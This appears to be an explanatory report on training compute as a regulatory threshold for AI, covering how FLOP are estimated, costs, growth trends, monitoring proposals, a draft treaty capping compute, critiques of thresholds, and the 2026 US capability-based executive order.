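# Training compute as a handle for AI regulation: why it tracks capability and how governments could monitor it

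## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in making an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. It also leaves physical traces, because the operations run on expensive chips that draw a lot of power, often for months. Governments have therefore begun to write it into AI rules. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models above 10^26. Whether a model exceeds either threshold can depend on which operations are counted.

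### Making and running a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of such a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment.

In the design stage, engineers choose the network's number of layers and its training data, usually testing their choices on small models first. In pre-training, the developer feeds in text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and the network predicts each next token. Software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. Sastry and colleagues identify training as the most compute-intensive part of development.

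The pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

During inference, when people use the trained model, its parameters stay fixed and it only runs forward, from question to answer. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model produces a great many answers. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts inference at roughly two thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Inference does not count towards training compute, although it often runs on the same kinds of chips.

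### The unit

Training compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many writers abbreviate as FLOPS, so the two are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and two would reach the same total in half a week.

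### Counting from the model

The first way to find the total needs no knowledge of the chips. Suppose a network has N parameters and reads D tokens in training. In an ordinary, "dense" network every parameter takes part in processing every token. On the forward pass, from input to prediction, each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The software then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives the reason why this backward pass costs about twice as much. At each layer the computer has to work out how the error depends on that layer's parameters. It also has to work out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, or it could not carry the calculation on to the layer before. Each of these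 takes about as many operations as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A dense model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Updating the parameters adds little to this total, since the software does it only once per batch of tokens.

The rule is a shortcut and can be inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, calculates the training compute of the original 2017 Transformer, the network design from which today's language models descend. A layer-by-layer count gives 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying 6 by all of the model's roughly 210 million parameters and its 7.5 billion training tokens gives about 9.5 × 10^18, which is over a third too high, mainly because some 60 million of those parameters are in lookup tables that turn words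 into numbers and require no arithmetic.

The correction is far larger for sparse models, also called mixtures of experts. These models divide many of their parameters into groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, because only those are used to process the token. A sparse model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 17 trillion tokens. That is a twentieth of the dense model's total and below both the European and American thresholds. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute unless the developer also gives the active share.

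### Counting from the hardware

The second way ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and its older guide collects published values from about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. One of Epoch AI's worked examples is OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI disclosed about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

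When Epoch AI has the details for both methods, it prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. The hardware method is still useful to a regulator because it doesn't require N and D, which the developer knows but which are commercial secrets. A compute provider, meaning a company that owns clusters of chips and rents them out, knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that it can learn this without seeing the model's design or its data.

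When neither method is possible, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. These estimates assume that compute predicts capability, so they can't be used to test whether it does, and Epoch AI warns users to exclude them from any such analysis.

### 10^26 FLOP in chips, power and money

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of recent years, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so finishing the run in that time requires about 29,000 chips.

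An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives nearly 1,400 watts per chip and 40 megawatts for the whole cluster.

The rent depends heavily on the contract. The run takes 69 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assumed $1.80 an hour in 2024 and called that optimistic. The market index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at about $2.80 in early 2026. Prices then climbed. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, and its *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its on-demand price at $4.50 from October. A customer renting 29,000 chips would presumably negotiate a price below $4.50.

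| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-seconds | 2.5 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| H100-class chips for 100 days | about 29,000 | about 2,900 |
| Power draw | about 40 megawatts | about 4 megawatts |
| Rent at $1.80 per chip-hour | $125 million | $12.5 million |
| Rent at $2.80 per chip-hour | $194 million | $19 million |
| Rent at $4.50 per chip-hour | $313 million | $31 million |

Heim and Koessler give lower costs of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. At their rental price, these costs require each chip to deliver about 7 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilisation near 70%. Epoch AI reports that typical utilisation is well below this. None of these figures includes staff or experiments.

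The hundred-day duration is also a choice, since a developer with ten times the chips could in principle finish in ten days. The largest data centre that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If a single run could use all of it at 40% utilisation, which is doubtful, 10^26 FLOP would take about two days and 10^25 less than five hours. The 29,000 chips in the example would make up 2% of that capacity. A training run that would be conspicuous at a small company could therefore be a minor job at a large one.

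### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They think the details matter little, because the totals for leading models grow about fourfold a year, and the successors of a model near a threshold today will be far above it. This is reasonable for the frontier as a whole, but for a single model close to the threshold, a factor of two decides whether a legal duty applies. Several unsettled choices about how to count compute can change the total by at least that much.

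Estimates of training compute depend partly on the number format. Chips can handle numbers at 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats are less precise but faster. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever its format. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows which chips were used and for how many days, but confuses these two formats, will be off by about a factor of two. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, does not report the format or whether training used the chip's specialised circuits, and Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. The definition of an operation also varies. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because the chip executes the pair as one instruction, while chip makers' speed figures count two.

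Epoch AI's convention counts only the compute that went into the final version of a model. It excludes small trial models and large runs that the developer abandoned, all of which a meter on the cluster would register. The two methods can therefore give different totals for the same project even when both are applied correctly.

Post-training is the most contested item. Heim and Koessler would exclude it for three reasons. First, scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, describe only pre-training. Second, companies that build on someone else's model fine-tune it repeatedly, and recounting compute for each version would be a burden. Third, post-training usually used around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. The third reason is weaker now because developers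 use much more reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. The 6 × N × D rule also fits reinforcement learning badly. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and learning from it takes about 6 more, but the developer may discard many attempts without learning from them.

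Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Developers increasingly train on text generated by existing models, and generating it takes compute. A dense model with a trillion parameters uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, which is 2% of the American threshold and 20% of the European one. Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, the total includes the compute used for both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

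Total training compute is hardest to define for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". A student with 50 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, even if training its teacher took 10^26. Epoch AI counts the compute of an earlier model when that model becomes a component of the new one. A teacher never becomes a component of its student, though much of what the student can do comes from it.

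A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change a model's compute total. Suppose pre-training takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning 2 × 10^25, synthetic data 10^25 and one abandoned run 1.5 × 10^25. The total is well below 10^26 FLOP on Heim and Koessler's count, but just above it, at 1.05 × 10^26, if everything is included.

### Growth, and the missing numbers

Until about 2010, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every two years, as chips improved. Then developers began to spend much more on each model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, doubling about every six months. An earlier OpenAI analysis, with about a tenth of the data, had found a faster doubling time of 3.4 months. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for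 frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it every 5.2 months and increases it tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year in a separate summary.

Faster chips account for only part of this growth. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Heffernan, the number of chips per cluster for frontier models has grown about 1.7× a year since 2018, the length of training runs 1.5× and the speed of each chip 1.4×. Most of the growth came from developers buying or renting more hardware and running it for longer, and the cost of training has risen 3.5× a year.

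The trend describes the leading models as a group, and individual companies depart from it. Each new GPT model from OpenAI used to take roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern in 2025, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* observed. Following it would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training.

It is hard to say how far the trend has held since then, because most 2026 totals for closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, are unpublished. Companies usually treat the figure as a competitive secret, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The report covers the developer Anthropic's unusual disclosure in December 2026 that most of its models that year had stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary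 of its findings is still that of xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth had continued at 5× a year, a training run should have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether any did, since a developer could have passed that mark without disclosing it.

Outside estimates of training compute can be too imprecise to show whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence ranges, which are within a factor of 3 for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It grades its GPT-4 estimate, which relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, as speculative. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP has a 90% range from about 3 × 10^24, well under the European threshold, to about 3 × 10^27.

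The developer can work out the total training compute before training starts, from the planned design and the amount of data, and it has good reason to because it must pay for tens of thousands of chips. A compute provider can track the chips and hours used during the run. The public gets an estimate only after release, if at all. For regulation, it matters what a government can find out and whether it can do so before the model is in use.

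## The case for watching compute

Before October 2023, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it to the public, according to Sastry and colleagues. That is late to start asking what the model can do and how well the company has secured it. Advocates of monitoring training compute hope governments can learn of models months earlier, when a developer is planning the training run or buying the chips.

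Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out, in 2018, how much compute matters for governing AI. In October 2022, before researchers had worked out more specific proposals, the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers. The same year, Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips keep logs with which a developer could prove what it had trained. In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and 17 co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, published a paper that combined these ideas into one argument. They agreed that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into a model, but disagreed about which policies, if any, would be desirable.

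### Four properties

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs on four properties.

Compute is detectable. A frontier cluster in 2024 could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. The building around it can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a power supply before it can open. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. A new training algorithm, by contrast, may be a few pages of code on a laptop. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a satellite image can't show whether anyone is training AI there.

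Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. And while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. But once somebody has published data or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Similarly, an operator who notices a hacker using a cluster can shut the hacker out, but a company can't recall a stolen file.

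Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Data is harder to quantify because quality matters as well as volume. Talent is harder still, because citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. Government tracking of scientists would also soon conflict with their civil liberties.

Finally, the supply chain for AI chips is far more concentrated than the sources of text or ideas. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government that wants to know where the chips go can start with a handful of sellers.

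| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements by Sastry and colleagues, not measurements. The last column matters most for the timing of regulation. A finished model is a file, and the largest openly published models fit into about one terabyte, the size of an ordinary hard drive, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). *The Closing Window* also says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few.

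Governments regulate most products when companies sell or use them, and could do the same with AI. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to be part of any regime but think they would fail against the worst risks. Regulators can't find every copy of a model, particularly after a leak or a theft. A small deployment can also do great damage, for instance if someone uses a model once to design a pathogen and then shares the design. And some risks could arise inside the company developing the model, before any release.

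The authors compare training with uranium enrichment. Both are slow and expensive, and both turn an input that is hard to produce into something with peaceful and dangerous uses. Inspectors have kept accounts of nuclear material for decades. Compute looks easier to control in one way, because some steps in the chip supply chain have a single supplier, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has at least six. But chips emit no radiation that port detectors could pick up, and a published model lets anyone with moderate skill skip the expensive stage, whereas weapon designs are of little use without the nuclear material. The comparison therefore supports monitoring training, but gives little reassurance about what happens afterwards.

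Watching compute doesn't help with small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Proponents acknowledge that their case applies only to large general-purpose models.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler want governments to use training compute as an initial filter, to pick out the few models that deserve closer scrutiny and exclude the rest.

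The argument rests on a trade-off: measures that track risk closely, such as tests of what a model can do, are expensive and open to dispute, while cheap, clear measures track it loosely. On this reasoning, a regulator should attach light, provisional duties to the crude measure and keep the heavy, lasting ones for the better measure. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, although user numbers are only a rough guide to how risky a platform is.

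Heim and Koessler think compute suits this role partly because a compute provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and because the developer knows it before training begins. Security measures can therefore be in place during the run, when a thief could already steal the model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and using more of it costs more, so a threshold spares small companies and universities.

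Tests of a model's abilities lack most of these advantages, although abilities also tend to rise with cost. Heim and Koessler would use such tests after the filter, not in place of it. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one, small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and a company could choose favorable tests or train its model to underperform on them. Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms, but there is no agreed way to calculate it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

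Heim and Koessler also claim that training compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. This is the weakest part of their argument. It holds for pre-training, but they would leave post-training out of the count, and they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer near the threshold could therefore stay under it by shifting effort from pre-training to post-training. They propose setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, because they expect that post-training won't lift a model past several generations of larger ones. The growth of reinforcement learning since then makes this less certain.

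A model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous. Compute predicts a model's prediction error, which predicts its abilities, which in turn predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can cope. The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether regulation can rely on compute at all, and Heim and Koessler concede that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would therefore use thresholds to let regulators see what is being built and to make companies spend money on understanding it. Some precautions can apply from the start, provided the company may drop them if tests show the model is harmless.

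They list several things a threshold should not do:

- It should not settle which safety measures a model finally needs. Tests and risk assessments should decide that.
- It should not govern particular uses of AI. A small model can discriminate in hiring or education as easily as a large one.
- It should not limit duties on copyright and privacy, which a developer can breach at any scale.
- It should not affect liability for damage or criminal law.

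In a complete body of AI law, they conclude, most requirements would have nothing to do with compute.

### Three routes to early notice

Training compute works as a filter only if someone knows how much a developer used. A government can ask the developer, observe the training run or track the chips, and Sastry and colleagues discuss versions of all three.

The developer's report is the most informative, because only the developer knows what it plans to build and why, but it is also the easiest to falsify. Tracking chips can give the earliest warning, since a company has to buy or rent them before it can train anything. One proposal is an international register in which makers and sellers record every transfer of advanced AI chips, each with its own identifier. Such a register would show who could train a large model, but somebody would have to observe the computers at work to find out who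 is doing so. Compute providers already record chip-hours to bill their customers. Training and inference also leave different traces. A cluster that serves the public exchanges data with the internet all day, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

Each route is supposed to cover a gap in the others. Suppose a developer reports a planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a rented data centre, but the provider's bills show 29,000 H100 chips in use for a hundred days, enough for about 10^26 FLOP at ordinary utilisation. Either the report was too low or the developer used half the time for something else, such as experiments or answering customers' queries. The pattern of network traffic could help show which. The register could reveal whether the company owns another 30,000 chips at a site it never mentioned.

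The cross-check is weakest for some of the largest companies. Google, Meta and Amazon own their data centres, so the developer and the compute provider are the same firm and its bills are not independent evidence. Sastry and colleagues suggest technical aids, including chips that keep tamper-resistant logs and "proof-of-learning", a method for showing how much compute a training run used. A regulator could require the developer to tie each proof to a particular data centre, to see how much of the centre's capacity remains unexplained. In 2024 these were research proposals, not working systems.

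### From watching to capping

Some researchers want governments to limit compute as well as watch it. Sastry and colleagues consider a few ways to do this, which they describe as speculative, such as chips that can't be linked in large numbers, or training runs that can't start until several parties have approved them cryptographically. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, proposed a much more definite plan. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to lead to human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

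*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans all training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until researchers had shown over several years that they could make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend, which might take decades.

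The limits are strict. The ceiling on training is a tenth of the European threshold, and developers have already passed it with fairly modest models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The limit on chips supports the limit on training by slowing anyone who tries to cheat with one permitted cluster. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24.

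The main reason to monitor compute is that the two leading powers don't trust each other. Each would assume the other was hiding a project, and promises about algorithms or intentions are nearly impossible to check. Training takes thousands of chips, which are physical and expensive, so inspectors can look for them. Scher and colleagues also want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because controlling a finished model would mean policing every machine able to run it.

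The authors don't think controlling compute is enough. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below the level at which monitoring starts, and the 16 permitted chips could train the model in a week. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

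Compute must be a far more reliable measure to justify a cap than to justify a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests, but a cap prevents the model from being built at all. Heim and Koessler warn against using compute this way, since a ban leaves no later stage at which better evidence could correct the crude measure. They allow exceptions where a threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies, but at the rental prices given earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $1 million to $3 million. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and argue that the limit should be low for that reason. Whether that is persuasive depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, and they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

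### A window that may close

A government that rejects the treaty today might want something like it later. In August 2026 Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, described 15 ways the government might lose that option. They fall into four groups: losing track of hardware, techniques that make compute limits ineffective, the creation of dangerous models, and politics.

Barnett judges five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Political obstacles, such as company lobbying or a refusal to admit inspectors, are mostly reversible because leaders can change their minds. Those involving knowledge and software are almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm, and estimates of how fast algorithms cut compute needs run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A state also cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted a model, since ordinary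 training leaves many copies on many chips. Hardware obstacles fall in between. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett points out that even if this remains true, a regime can fail if the untracked remainder is large enough for a dangerous training run.

There is no agreed sign that a government has waited too long, so Barnett recommends cheap steps now. These include locating existing chips, building location checks into new ones, steering small customers towards cloud services instead of selling them hardware, and requiring developers to report on capabilities and incidents. Someone who thinks a ban would be a mistake could still support most of these steps as insurance.

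The argument poses a problem for its own supporters, because if algorithms improve at close to the upper estimates, tracking chips gives governments a few years at most. They would be building a large apparatus for a short-lived tool. Sastry and colleagues had already conceded a milder version of this. They thought that compute policy might affect when dangerous abilities spread but not whether they do, and that society should use the time to build defences.

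### Risks that the advocates name

Watching compute means collecting information about what people do with computers, and Sastry and colleagues discuss the risks at length. Records of cloud use can expose individuals' private affairs and companies' plans. A regulator that knew the size and timing of every frontier training run would be an especially attractive target for spies, and an employee who left the regulator for an AI company could bring valuable knowledge about that company's competitors. A leak might even help a rival catch up, which would defeat part of the purpose of monitoring.

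They also worry about power. Whoever can grant or refuse compute controls a resource that much of the economy may come to depend on. Large companies might capture the regulator and use it against smaller competitors, and a government might use it against dissenters. If officials had a remote switch to turn chips off, a hacker could find it too. The paper cites Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, two critics of AI licensing, on several of these points.

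The first proposed safeguard is to exempt consumer devices and small clusters from the rules. This is easier than it sounds because data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Regulators should collect as little information as possible, and future technology might let them learn only whether a company had complied. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar approach to confirm facts about a warhead without learning its design. Regulators should impose controls in advance only when the potential harm is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Officials should review thresholds at least once a year, and the law should provide for court appeals, public reports and whistleblower protection.

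These answers work well for a reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP, a threshold only large companies can afford to reach. They work much less well for the draft treaty, because many university laboratories and start-ups could buy more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the treaty's powers but reply that the present course is worse, since a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in command of it. This reply depends on their forecast, and it doesn't show that a ban is safer for liberty than reporting and testing would be. They do object to monitoring consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it could work. They would restrict research instead, which would shift part of the surveillance from computer owners to AI researchers.

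## The case for judging models or companies instead of compute

Laws and voluntary codes for frontier AI largely agree on what a developer should do, such as publish a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities and protect the model from theft. They differ on what to govern, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Critics of compute thresholds think a regulator should look at what a model can do, or at the company that builds it.

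### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) starts from the idea that a government can control a risk only if it knows where the risk comes from. Doctors in the 1300s did not know that rats carried the plague, and Hooker thinks governments that rely on compute may have similarly misidentified the source of risk. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models. Cohere summarised her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

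Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM (176 billion). On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the average of the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons count parameters, not compute, which weakens them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as BLOOM takes just as much compute to train, so some of the gain may come from longer training. But Hooker also lists improvements that add little or no training compute, such as cleaning data, training small models on the outputs of larger ones, and connecting models to search engines and other tools. A new network design could change the relationship between compute and capability altogether.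 She doubts that any forecast of what compute could achieve in computer vision would have held up after convolutional networks, a design suited to images, arrived around 2012.

Regulators could not determine a model's risk from even a perfect forecast of its abilities. If two developers train models with the same compute, but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a compute threshold treats both models the same.

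Hooker also thinks governments have set their thresholds in the wrong place. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems occur far below 10^25 FLOP. When she wrote, no model in use reached the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and neither the US nor the EU had explained why it chose its number. Heim and Koessler can answer that their filter is for new and severe dangers, and that other laws should deal with privacy at any scale. In that case, Hooker argues, governments should name the dangers and show evidence that those dangers begin near the threshold.

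That evidence is hard to get. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, whereas a regulator needs to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Hooker reports that coding ability has risen fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but that many other abilities have not.

Compute thresholds are also hard to set for specialised models. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, yet Hooker saw no clear sign that it and similar models were riskier than their predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training set. Galactica-120B has biological abilities but would probably not have counted as a biological model, because most of its training data was not biological.

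### A threshold that moves

Training compute grows several-fold a year, so a fixed threshold soon covers a different set of models. Fixed thresholds work in medicine because the quantities they apply to, such as birth weight, barely change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator could have more large, ordinary models than it can handle and still miss a small, dangerous one.

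Hooker proposes that a regulator rank new models on an index each year and examine the top 5–10%, so that the threshold adjusts automatically. The EU's poverty line works similarly. It is set at 60% of median income, so it rises with incomes. The index would combine compute with other measures, such as tests of biological or cyber abilities and ratings of general performance. Regulators would rank general-purpose and biological models separately. They would also publish a standard for counting FLOP and state which risks they want to catch.

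A steady number of cases would help new government testing bodies build their skills. But the scheme would lose much of the early notice that makes compute attractive. A developer can't know before training whether its model will rank in the top tenth, because the tests in the index can't be run until the model exists. The outcome also depends on which models are ranked. If every hobbyist's model counts, the top tenth could contain thousands of them.

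### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written such thresholds into their safety policies (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). These thresholds covered abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

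Judging models by their abilities is attractive because it doesn't matter how a model acquired them. A regulator could act on a small model that can break into computer networks and ignore a huge one that can't. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a legal definition of frontier models based on what they can do and keep it current.

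The US government adopted a version of this approach in June 2026. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes President Trump's order of 2 June as a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA designates these models after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

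The agencies also had to design a framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose partners for early access together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

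An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could fit that into their usual preparations for release. Federal News Network also quotes him as saying that the framework is only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the framework could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The tests also leave out other dangers, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

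Outsiders can't tell how well the framework works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents. They still had not published the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) or by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Officials have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since an adversary could use them to learn which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that researchers and smaller companies can't know where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

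The arrangement may also be less voluntary than the text suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. ARI (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that officials are "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. If they are right, companies are bound by a rule they cannot read.

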